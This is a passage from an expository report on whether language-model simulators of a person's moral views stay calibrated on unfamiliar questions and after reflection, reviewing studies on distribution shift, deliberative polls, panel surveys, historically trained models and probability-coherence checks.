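A distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to calibrate a predictor and the cases it is later used on. The mildest kind for a simulator is a new question on a familiar topic. For example, the woman has answered survey questions about factory farming and animal testing, and the engineer asks the simulator whether she would allow octopus farming. Her earlier answers are relevant, and the training text contains many arguments about animals.

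A topic with little public debate is harder. The woman has never mentioned digital minds, and few people like her have either. Most text on the subject probably comes from philosophers and people who work with computers, so a model may have learned their views but have little evidence about anyone else's.

Reflection is a different kind of shift, because the topic can be familiar. The engineer might ask about eating meat, on which the woman has written forty letters. But if the engineer calibrated the simulator on what people say when asked, its confidence applies to the answer the woman would give tonight, not the one she would give after a month of reflection.

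New questions and new topics can both spoil calibration by changing the mix of predictions that get the same confidence. Suppose the simulator gives 300 of its predictions on familiar questions a confidence of 80%. For 200 of them, the person's earlier answers are directly relevant, and the simulator is right 90% of the time. For the other 100, it relies on stereotypes and is right 60% of the time. In total, 240 of the 300 predictions are correct, so the 80% is calibrated. If half the predictions on a new question rely on stereotypes, accuracy falls to 75%. On a topic where nobody's earlier answers are relevant, every prediction relies on stereotypes, and accuracy falls to 60%. The simulator is as accurate as before on each kind of prediction, but it becomes overconfident overall because it still gives both kinds a confidence of 80%.

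The stereotypes can also be wrong on a new topic. If the simulator predicts that religious people oppose protecting digital minds and most of them don't, it will be wrong about most religious people at once.

Reflection can have the same effect on the numbers without any gap in the simulator's knowledge. Suppose the simulator is perfectly calibrated for tonight's answers, so that of the people it gives an 80% chance of saying "yes", 80% do. If a third of the people on each side then change their minds during reflection, 60% of this group will end up saying "yes" (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3), as will 40% of the group given a 20% chance. The engineer could correct for this by moving every probability towards 50%. But 80% also becomes 60% if a quarter of the "yes" side change their minds and nobody on the "no" side does, and in that case 20% falls to 15%. She can't tell from tonight's answers which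 correction to use, and nobody has the reflective answers that would settle it.

### A correction applied to the wrong questions

Now suppose the engineer's simulator originally gave its predictions a confidence of 95% but was right 80% of the time on familiar questions. She relabels 95% as 80%, which matches its accuracy on those questions. On unfamiliar questions, the simulator still gives 95% and her correction still turns it into 80%, but accuracy is 60%. The table gives the Brier scores, counting a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

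| Confidence | Brier score, familiar (80% right) | Brier score, unfamiliar (60% right) |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, uncorrected | 0.183 | 0.363 |
| 80%, corrected | 0.160 | 0.280 |
| 50% for everything | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The correction still helps on unfamiliar questions, reducing overconfidence from 35 points to 20. But even after the correction, the simulator's confidence scores worse there than a constant 50% would. Someone who relied on predictions with at least 75% confidence would expect about 20 mistakes in every 100 and get 40.

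A correction can also make calibration worse. Suppose the simulator had been underconfident on familiar questions, giving 70% when it was right 80% of the time, and the engineer had raised its confidence to 80%. On the unfamiliar questions, where it was right 60% of the time, the correction would have increased its overconfidence from ten points to twenty.

None of this has to happen. A simulator might produce 95% confidence on familiar questions and only 65% on unfamiliar ones. The correction for 65% would then apply, and it might be about right. So it matters a great deal how far confidence falls when accuracy falls.

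### Confidence usually falls too little

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) cites 2019 work by Ovadia and colleagues for the warning that confidence may stop being reliable on new tasks. But Michael and colleagues list a later paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), among those suggesting that language models might overcome poor calibration as they become more sophisticated.

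Michael and colleagues' preregistered study had mixed results. In their life-expectancy test, they varied only the difficulty, by asking for the chance that a guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The models gave an average chance of 34.2% at one year, when the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% at 20 years, when it was 92.0%. Confidence changes with difficulty, but less than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect.

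The same thing happened with ordinary questions. The models were overconfident on the law-school logic puzzles, where they were right 58.6% of the time. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well, all but the smallest were underconfident.

Some models adjusted their confidence to difficulty far better than others. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty in the life-expectancy test. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls in step with accuracy as questions get harder, and a slope of about 1 means that confidence hardly changes. Claude Haiku 3, from 2024, had a slope of 0.996. The six chat models averaged 0.732, while the five reasoning models averaged 0.168, and DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053. So the hard-easy effect isn't inevitable, and good reasoning models may largely avoid it.

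However, the difficulty in this test was plain from the question, since it is harder to guess a lifespan to within one year than to within twenty. A simulator can't tell from the question about digital minds that it lacks its usual evidence about people. It would have to detect that by itself, and Michael and colleagues point out that a system answering questions unlike those it learned from may lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing.

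### How far good calibration carries over

Finlay and colleagues tested whether calibration learned on one task carries over to others. They trained two language models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to state accurate confidence in their answers to maths problems. They then tested the models on GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions that the models nearly always got wrong). The table shows the expected calibration error before and after the training.

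| Questions | 7B before | 7B after | 30B before | 30B after | Accuracy after (7B, 30B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.137 | 0.022 | 78%, 82% |
| GPQA | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.248 | 0.025 | 38%, 58% |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.298 | 0.111 | 63%, 57% |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.887 | 0.399 | 5%, 5% |

Training on maths improved calibration on every test, including those unrelated to maths. On GPQA, the larger model was almost as well calibrated as on the maths problems. In the other cases, the calibration error was at least about three times as large as on maths, and on SimpleQA it was more than ten times as large. Only 5% of the SimpleQA answers were correct, so the models' confidence must have averaged about 25% or more. The comparison slightly exaggerates how much calibration worsens outside maths, because the researchers used the maths test questions to choose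 which version of each model to report.

Calibration error can also be low when a model has lost resolution, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The 7B model's calibration error on GPQA was only 0.093, but its Brier score was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have scored by giving every answer the same 38% confidence. Its confidence was roughly right on average but almost useless for deciding which answers to trust.

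Another comparison from the same experiment suggests a risk in picking a simulator by its record on familiar questions, because the model that was better calibrated on the familiar task was worse calibrated on the others. The models stated their confidence before and after reasoning. In the main version, Finlay and colleagues trained the early confidence to match how often the model solved that problem over many attempts, and the late confidence to match whether this particular answer was correct. In an alternative version, they swapped the two targets. For the 7B model, the swapped version had a slightly lower calibration error on maths, the familiar task (0.024 against 0.028), but a considerably higher one on TriviaQA (0.128 against 0.082) and a much higher one on SimpleQA (0.529 against 0.296).

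*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested a method closer to the engineer's relabelling. It used nine reasoning models from the Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek families, each with at most 14 billion parameters. The method uses one set of questions to learn how a model's token probabilities relate to the chance that it gives the same answer twice. This agreement is a substitute for correctness, so the method needs no answer key. It then uses the relationship to relabel the token probabilities on other questions, from the same set or a different one. The numbers are again calibration errors, measured against the correct answers.

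| Questions | Uncorrected | Correction from the same set | Correction from a different set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.140 |
| Science and general knowledge | 0.29 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Maths in other languages | 0.135 | – | 0.081 |

On science and general knowledge, a correction learned from a different set of questions still helped, though it left almost twice as much error as one learned from the same set. A correction learned from problems in one group of languages also helped with problems in another. But applying a correction from one collection of maths problems to another left the models worse calibrated than using no correction.

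So a correction did not always carry over to other questions on the same subject. An engineer who reuses a correction from factory farming for octopus farming because both are about animals could end up with worse calibration in the same way. Zollo and colleagues note that the method's mathematical guarantee no longer holds when the calibration and test questions come from different distributions. The usual guarantees of conformal prediction, another way of attaching reliable uncertainty to a model's outputs, have the same limitation.

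Zollo and colleagues had more success when they first learned a new confidence score from the model's internal activity and then corrected that score. After a change of question set, the calibration error was 0.095 on maths and 0.157 on science and general knowledge. Asking each model a question 100 times and counting how often its answers agreed lowered the error to 0.035 and 0.141. Repeated sampling needs no correction from other questions, so it avoids the problem of carrying one over to new questions. It fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, which may well happen if a simulator applies one stereotype to everyone on a new topic.

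### Image models that stayed calibrated

Some predictors do not become overconfident on unfamiliar cases. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six networks that recognise objects in photographs, three of them older designs (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) and three "current-generation" models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). On the standard ImageNet test photographs, the current models were more accurate but worse calibrated, because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.094.

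On a newer collection of photographs, the current models' calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' rose by 0.016 to 0.051. On 7,500 natural photographs that other researchers had chosen because an older network misclassifies them, the older models became much worse calibrated and the current ones stayed about the same.

Part of the explanation is that two errors cancelled out. The current models started out underconfident, and unfamiliar pictures, as usual, lowered accuracy more than confidence. The current models also shifted less towards overconfidence than the older models did, which is more encouraging because it doesn't depend on their having started out underconfident.

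The language models in Michael and colleagues' study were overconfident on average and had this cushion only on easy questions. Calibrating a simulator perfectly on familiar questions removes any cushion it had. Hekler and colleagues saw this with ConvNeXt. A simple temperature adjustment reduced its calibration error on familiar photographs from 0.094 to 0.016 but increased it on photographs that fool older networks. The adjustment also increased EVA's error on heavily distorted pictures, by 0.018 at the second-highest level of distortion and 0.034 at the highest.

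The current models' robustness also didn't carry over to another field. Hekler and colleagues trained four of the designs further on photographs of skin lesions and tested them on distorted pictures. All four, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, made more mistakes and had higher calibration error. They conclude that the robustness comes from training on vast amounts of similar data rather than from the design of the networks.

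If they are right, language models might stay calibrated on new questions about animals, politics or medicine, because their training text covers these topics in great detail. By the same reasoning, the models are less likely to stay calibrated on topics that hardly anyone has recorded an opinion about.

### Predicting answers to questions a person hasn't been asked

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer language models on new questions about familiar topics. It used a long-running Dutch panel that surveys the same households every year. In one of its two tasks, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted how 500 people answered the panel's regular 2023 questions on subjects such as health, family, politics and religion. The models could use a person's earlier answers to one-off surveys, but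 not to the regular questions. The table shows how often a prediction exactly matched the person's answer.

| Information about the person | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | – | – |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 51.5% | 48.6% |
| Also a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 52.8% | 49.7% |
| Also the earlier answers closest in meaning | 53.1% | 53.4% | 51.0% |

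Adding years of a person's answers to other questions improved the models' predictions by about two points over using age, income, household and so on. Some of that gain came from picking out the earlier answers closest in meaning to the new question. For questions about digital minds, there may be no close earlier answers, so the gain could be even smaller.

Jia and colleagues didn't measure confidence, but their results show when models should be less confident. The models were least accurate on questions that people answer in many different ways, and about people whose answers follow rare patterns. Models may be able to handle the first case, since Dillion and colleagues found that they usually state lower confidence when people disagree. The second case is harder because a simulator calibrated on a representative sample has mostly learned how often it is right about typical people. It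 will tend to be overconfident about someone unusual unless it identifies her as unusual.

More encouragingly for moral questions, the predicted distributions of answers came closest to the real ones on family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity. They were further off on personality, social life and leisure. Jia and colleagues suggest that stable attributes and values are easier to predict than matters that depend on a person's particular experiences. But the panel's questions on values were mostly about long-debated subjects, so we can't infer from this result how the models would do on new ones.

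### The dispute over reworded scenarios

Dillion and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 short moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues suspected that the models did well because they had already seen similar text. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 scenarios so that the sentence looked almost the same but meant something different.

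They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur rate both versions. Centaur is a version of Llama trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments. The table shows how the average ratings changed in four cases.

| Original and reworded action | People | GPT-4o-mini |
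|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame / shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour / mosquito | −2.36 / 1.22 | −3.47 / −3.28 |

All four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. Rewording the scenarios moved people's average ratings by 2.20 points, while it moved GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, Llama's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to text with similar wording rather than similar meaning, and that researchers have to check them against people for every new use.

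The same data show that a model can answer consistently and still be far from people's views, a point Schröder and colleagues don't pursue. They asked each model every question ten times. GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings of the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of only 0.07, although their average was more than five points away from people's. Anyone who measured confidence by repeated sampling would have found the model almost certain. People's ratings had a standard deviation of 2.93, so the model missed both the average view and the extent of the disagreement.

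Dillion and colleagues replied in 2026 that some of the reworded scenarios barely make sense, such as one in which someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten. When they asked people how confusing each scenario was, Schröder and colleagues' new versions got an average rating of 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals. Schröder and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem and told participants that strange wording was not an error, but that instruction doesn't clarify what a confusing scenario means.

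Dillion and colleagues also wrote 72 new scenarios by changing morally important features of old ones, such as the harm done, the help given, the victim's vulnerability or whether the act was intentional. People found the new scenarios almost as clear as the old ones, with confusion ratings of 1.58 for the new and 1.44 for the old. Ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen 3 32B correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97 to 0.98 on the old scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones. The average error rose by 0.08 points on the nine-point scale, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.20).

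This null result is fairly informative. When Dillion and colleagues randomly split their human participants in half, the two halves' average ratings of a scenario differed by 0.23 points, which is more than the largest increase in error within the interval.

Their explanation of Schröder and colleagues' result is less secure. On those 30 pairs, the models' error was 1.08 points larger for the new version than for the old. Controlling for how confusing people found the scenarios reduced the difference to 0.63 points, which was still statistically significant. The difference lost significance only when the analysis also controlled for how much people disagreed, which left an estimate of 0.44 points, with an interval from −0.21 to 1.08. Disagreement may mean that a scenario is unclear or that the moral question is difficult, and Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't rule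 out that models do worse on difficult questions.

Confusion explains only some of the failures, because some of the worst errors involved clear sentences. One described campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners, and another described someone who pays off debts before buying food for their children. People gave the second an average rating of −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini gave it 3.81.

Each team's choice of scenarios probably affected its result. Schröder and colleagues looked for sentences in which familiar words would mislead a model, while Dillion and colleagues changed the features that usually drive moral judgment. A simulator will seldom face questions designed to mislead it, but a question about digital minds could do so similarly, since much of the wording would resemble familiar arguments about animals, slavery or property, which might not be the ones that matter to the person.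 Newer models may also be better at detecting when a question is odd. GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated at 0.81 with their actual ratings, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5 and 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini.

The dispute concerns the average ratings of large groups, so a model could pass both tests without being able to predict any individual's ratings. The participants gave quick ratings, and nobody asked what they would think after reflection. People also already have settled intuitions about the acts in the scenarios, such as lying, cruelty and helping a friend, even if they have never read the exact sentences. Someone who has never considered whether a computer program can suffer may have no such intuition for a model to predict.

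### From factual questions to moral ones

Most of the numbers above come from trivia, maths and photographs, but there are two reasons to think they apply to moral views too. First, the simulator's prediction of the woman's answer is right or wrong in the same way as an answer to a trivia question, because whether she would say "yes" or "no" tonight is a matter of fact, even if there are no moral facts. Second, the hard-easy effect doesn't seem to depend on the subject. It appears in both people and models whenever confidence responds less to difficulty than accuracy does.

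Calibration was so bad on SimpleQA partly because accuracy fell to 5%, which can happen when a question has thousands of conceivable answers. A simulator that predicts "yes" or "no" will be right about half the time even if it knows nothing, provided its errors are unrelated to the answers. If it stated 80% confidence, it would be overconfident by 30 points, which is serious but far less than the worst results on factual questions.

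Predictions about different people's views on the same question can also be wrong in the same direction, which is less common with answers to separate trivia questions. Suppose the simulator gives an average chance of 60% that people would favour protecting digital minds, and the true figure is 30%. Testing it on ten thousand people instead of a hundred won't make that error cancel out. On the next unfamiliar topic, its estimate may be too low. The simulator could therefore be well calibrated over many such topics, and the engineer still wouldn't know whether its estimate was too high or too low on this one. To learn how reliable it is on unfamiliar topics in general, she needs answers about many of them, not just many people's answers about one.

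Unlike the correct answer to a factual question, the woman's answer can change through reflection while the question stays exactly the same. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and even in the reworded scenarios, people's answers changed because the wording did. The factual evidence gives the engineer good reason to suspect that a simulator is overconfident about what the woman would say tonight about digital minds, but it doesn't show whether a month of reflection would make her more or less likely to say "yes".

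## How calibration could be checked when the reflective answer is never seen

Nobody can directly check a simulator's calibration on reflective views, because nobody has recorded what a person concludes after an ideal course of reflection. Even a modest course, such as a month with a fixed reading list, would take a lot of each participant's time.

When the reflective answer is never seen, researchers can instead test the simulator on a recorded outcome that resembles a reflective view. They can also test whether the simulator's probabilities are consistent with one another, which requires no outcome.

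### Stand-ins for the reflective answer

| Stand-in | What the simulator predicts | What someone observes | What we have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | A participant's answer after a briefing and discussion | Her answers before and after | A short organised discussion changes minds much as long reflection would |
| Panel survey | A member's answer in a later year | Her answers in both years | The changes that years bring resemble the changes that reflection brings |
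| Later writings | What a thinker will argue later in life | The later books and essays | Thinkers change their views mainly by reflecting |
| Model trained only on old text | Moral opinion after the text ends | Later surveys | Later opinion is closer to what earlier people would have concluded on reflection |

### Before and after a deliberative poll

The closest stand-in for the reflective answer is probably the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the method, organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. The aim is to learn what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply.

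*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used a poll of this kind to test simulators. The poll, America in One Room, brought together 526 registered American voters in 2019. GPT-5.1 answered 72 of its questions as each of these voters, on a scale from 0 to 10, once without the briefing materials and once with them. Four other models answered 20 of the questions, and three of those models did so for only 100 of the voters. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

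The table shows the average change on five questions about supporters of the other party, such as whether "those people" are thinking clearly. A positive number means more hostility.

| Who answered | Change after the briefing |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

A prediction of no change would have been off by 0.21 points, less than any of the five models. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, moving in the opposite direction to people on 12 of 47, compared with four of the five questions about the other party.

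Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini each became 0.75 points less hostile. The researchers conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's move in the wrong direction. The result also suggests that more than half of Gemini's 1.36-point shift may have had nothing to do with the briefing's arguments. A before-and-after test of a simulator therefore needs an irrelevant briefing as a control.

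The human side of the test needs a control too, since some people change their answers between two polls without deliberating. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three other deliberative polls, with transcripts of the discussions and answers from before and after them, but one poll had no control group.

Wali and Tayyab didn't test calibration. Each model gave only its best guess, as a single whole number at temperature zero. The models received only the briefing and 13 demographic facts about each person, while the real participants also had discussions. Adding a simulated discussion reduced GPT-5.1's shift from +0.50 to +0.17, but increased Gemini's from 6.5 times to about 18 times the participants' shift.

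The same poll could support a calibration test. An engineer would give the simulator a participant's first answers and the briefing, and ask for the probability that the participant's final answer falls on the "yes" side of the scale. She would then compare the simulator's Brier score with that of a predictor that uses only the overall rate at which people change sides. If 85% of participants stay on their original side, this predictor gives every participant an 85% chance of staying and scores 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13. The simulator would have to score lower than that to show any ability to predict who changes sides.

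### The same people years later

A panel survey asks the same people questions year after year. Jia and colleagues used a Dutch one, but their simulators also gave only best guesses.

One of their analyses comes closer to measuring confidence. They trained a separate statistical model to predict, from the question's topic and format and facts about the person, whether each of GPT-5.4's predictions would match the person's real answer. Only about 53% of GPT-5.4's predictions matched, but the statistical model was right about whether they would 70.5% of the time. So some information about when to trust GPT-5.4 was available without asking it how sure it was. Much of this information was about the questions rather than the people, since GPT-5.4's predictions were more often right when a question offered fewer possible answers.

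*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) creates a forecasting task from a longer panel, which surveyed Americans in six waves between 1986 and 2019. The paper describes simulating such long-term change as an unsolved problem.

Part of the change in any panel is only wavering. In the data used by *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), people answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, and their answers fell on different sides of the midpoint in 8.1% of cases. If 12% of answers in a panel changed sides over ten years, wavering could account for most of the change. People simulated by a Qwen model with existing methods wavered more, switching sides between two independent answers in 14.9 to 18.1% of cases, so a panel of them would show changes of opinion that never happened. The paper's own method reduced this to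 7.4%.

Even a lasting change may not come from reflection. If the woman comes to favour protecting digital minds because all her friends do, the panel records the same "yes" as if she had thought it through. The later waves also mostly repeat old questions. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work by Kim and Lee, who trained a language model on successive waves of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Their model predicted individuals' missing answers well but did less well on questions the survey had never asked. For unfamiliar questions, the useful wave of a panel is the first one that asks about a subject.

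One advantage of panels over the other stand-ins is that individual members' answers rarely appear in public text. A model's training data may cover the events of 2023 but probably doesn't include what a particular Dutch householder told the survey that year.

### A thinker's later writings

The British government imprisoned the philosopher Bertrand Russell in 1918 over his campaign against the First World War. By 1940 he supported the war against Nazi Germany. A simulator could read everything he published before 1930 and give a probability that he would support such a war ten years later, and anyone could check that prediction against his later writings.

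Russell thought about moral questions for a living and published his reasons, so this stand-in, unlike a survey, lets a reader judge whether he changed his mind because of an argument, an event or a change in the company he kept. In the kidney experiments by Keswani and colleagues, people's choices came without reasons, so there was no way to tell whether a person was tired or working something out.

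Russell alone can't show whether a probability of 30% was calibrated. The engineer would need hundreds of claims by many thinkers, chosen before she read the thinkers' later works. Otherwise she would probably pick the famous changes of mind and miss the many views that stayed the same. People who publish moral arguments may also reflect very differently from the woman, who doesn't have to defend her old views in print.

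The biggest difficulty is that an ordinary language model was probably trained on Russell's later writings too, so its forecast could be confident and correct because the outcome was in its training data.

### Models whose training text ends in the past

Telling a current model to forget everything after 1930 is not a reliable remedy. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that such an instruction works when a question asks directly for the later fact, but much less well when the later fact is only causally related to the question. In an example from *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B had to predict, as of April 2024, whether Tesla would reveal its Robotaxi before 9 August, and its reasoning included the fact that the event took place in October.

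A safer remedy is to train a model only on old text. Talkie, one of the largest such models, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several models of this kind, with training text that ends between 1875 and 1930. It scores their probabilities on ordinary text rather than moral opinions, using the number of bits needed to encode each byte (roughly one character) with those probabilities. This is a proper score, like the Brier score, and lower is better. The basic version of Talkie needed 1.14 bits per byte for text from before its cutoff and 1.61 for later text, a 41% increase. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has a 2023 cutoff, the increase was 42%.

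Both models became much worse at predicting text people wrote after the models' training text ended. We can't tell from these figures how much of the decline comes from new values and how much from new names and events. The score also doesn't show whether the models were overconfident.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked 240 participants to guess whether a model would call various contested acts good, bad or neither. The model was Talkie for one group and GPT-5.5 for the other. This tested how people living now picture the past, not whether Talkie could foresee later opinion. To test foresight, someone could ask Talkie many questions such as the probability that most Americans would one day approve of marriage between black and white people, and compare its answers with later polls.

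We would still learn little about individuals from success on that test. Public opinion can change because older people die and younger people replace them, even if no one changes their mind. Treating later opinion as what earlier people would have concluded on reflection also assumes that moral opinion improves with time, which is disputed.

### From the stand-in to the real target

Relying on any of these stand-ins is itself a distribution shift, and a simple bound shows how much it could matter. Let f be the fraction of some group who say "yes" after a deliberative poll, g the fraction who would say "yes" after ideal reflection, and d the fraction who would end up on different sides in the two cases. Then

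|f − g| ≤ d

Suppose a simulator gives each person in a group an 80% chance of saying "yes", and 80% of them do say "yes" after the poll. If ideal reflection would change at most 10% of their answers, between 70% and 90% would then say "yes". If it would change at most 40%, the range is 40% to 100%, and good calibration on the poll is very weak evidence of good calibration on the reflective answers.

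Researchers could measure d between shorter and longer courses of reflection, though nobody can measure it for ideal reflection. If 15% of participants changed sides between the first day and the end of the first month, but only 3% did so in the following two months, we would have some reason to expect that further reflection would change little. If people kept changing sides at the same rate, we should not treat the result of a short poll as a reflective view.

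### A check that needs no outcome

Suppose the simulator gives a 60% chance that the woman will favour legal protection for digital minds after her month of reflection. Her discussion partner will present one of two arguments, and the simulator treats both as equally likely. In separate conversations, the engineer asks what the chance would be if the partner presented the first argument, and what it would be if the partner presented the second. The simulator answers 90% and 50%.

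These numbers can't all be right, because the average of 90% and 50% is 70%. In general, a forecaster's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to hold after learning more:

p = Σₑ P(e) × pₑ

Here p is the forecaster's current probability, e is something the forecaster might learn, P(e) is the probability of learning it, and pₑ is the probability the forecaster would give after learning e.

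The check doesn't show which number is wrong. Raising the 60% to 70% would fix the problem, but so would lowering the 90% to 70%. The simulator might also be wrong that the arguments are equally likely. If the partner had only a 25% chance of choosing the first, the average would be 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 60%.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses the idea of a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, to explain why incoherent numbers are hard to interpret as beliefs at all. If the engineer agrees to trade at the simulator's probabilities, a bettor can buy a ticket from her for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the woman ends up in favour. He can also bet 20 cents at even odds that the partner will choose the second argument.

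If the partner chooses the first, the bettor sells the ticket back for 90 cents and loses his 20-cent bet. If the partner chooses the second, the bettor sells the ticket back for 50 cents and wins the bet. Either way, the bettor makes 10 cents and the engineer loses 10 cents.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a closely related rule in 1984 and called it the reflection principle. It says that if someone supposes she will later give a claim a probability of r, then on that supposition she should give it a probability of r now:

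P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

Averaging over all values of r gives the rule that the present probability must equal the expected value of the later one. Despite its name, the principle is about a person's trust in her own future beliefs, not moral reflection.

Critics of the principle point out that we shouldn't always trust our future beliefs. Someone who expects a drug to convince her that she can fly should not believe it now. The woman may likewise distrust the beliefs she would hold after a year with a digital companion, if she thinks attachment would cloud her judgment. She can then reasonably be 50% sure today that digital minds deserve protection while expecting to be 90% sure after that year.

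The check on the simulator avoids this objection if it tests the simulator's probability that she will reach a certain conclusion, rather than her own confidence in that conclusion. The simulator also doesn't have to predict that her view will stay the same. It can coherently give a 40% chance that she would say "yes" tonight and a 70% chance that she would say it after a month, because these are different events.

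### How coherent language models are

Statisticians call a sequence of probabilities with this property a martingale. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites an earlier finding that language models violate the martingale property even in simple artificial experiments.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' forecasts of real events were consistent with each other. They asked models for the probability of one event, the probability of a second, and the probability of the first with and without the second. They counted the answers as a failure if they were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, failed on 45 to 69% of the sets of questions, depending on where the questions came from and how the researchers measured inconsistency.

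Current models can do much better. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven models short sets of records, such as the past accuracy of several sources that disagreed about whether a textile plant would close. In separate conversations, each model estimated how likely it was that the plant would close, that a particular source was careful, and that the plant would close if that source was careful or careless. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the averages implied by its other answers by 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9 points.

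The other models had larger gaps, especially when the records used words such as "usually" instead of numbers and the claim had several connected parts. On those questions, Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was 0.80 in log-odds, about the difference between 50% and 69%. The woman's letters would also give evidence in words and would rarely bear directly on digital minds, so results on the harder questions are probably a better guide to how simulators would perform, though none of Potash's questions concerned moral views.

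Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate lasting incoherence from variation in the answers. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the gap. Gemini's gaps were more likely to persist across wordings.

In all seven models, larger gaps between the two estimates went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62), so an engineer could use a large gap as a warning even when she can't observe the outcome. Part of this relationship is automatic, because if two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. Replacing the direct answer with the average gave a more accurate estimate in only 39 to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

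### Growing surer by thinking

A related test looks at what happens as a model reasons. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had GPT-4o rate how strongly a model's text supported a claim at successive points in its reasoning. They then fitted a line relating the change in belief to the belief before it:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. For a coherent reasoner, it should be about zero, because nobody should be able to use her current belief to predict which way it will move. A positive slope means that reasoning tends to push the model further towards the side it already favoured.

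The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2025 or earlier, with three different prompts. When the models reasoned step by step about value-laden questions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, the slope was positive for all 18 combinations of model and prompt. It averaged 0.103, compared with 0.037 on forecasting questions. With a slope of 0.1, a claim rated 90% likely gains four percentage points more per step than one rated 50% likely. Telling the models to think critically made little difference on the value-laden questions.

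In forecasting, steeper slopes went with worse Brier scores. He et al. couldn't test this on the value-laden questions, which have no answer key. They also measured the models' own opinions, not predictions about a person. But if a simulator shows the same pattern, it may lean slightly towards "yes" after reading the woman's letters and become more confident the longer it reasons, without any new evidence about her.

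The slope alone may not reveal the error in the earlier example. If reasoning raised every probability by ten points, turning 60% into 70% and 30% into 40%, the slope would be zero even though the changes were predictable. An engineer using the score should therefore also check whether the average change is zero.

### Coherent and wrong

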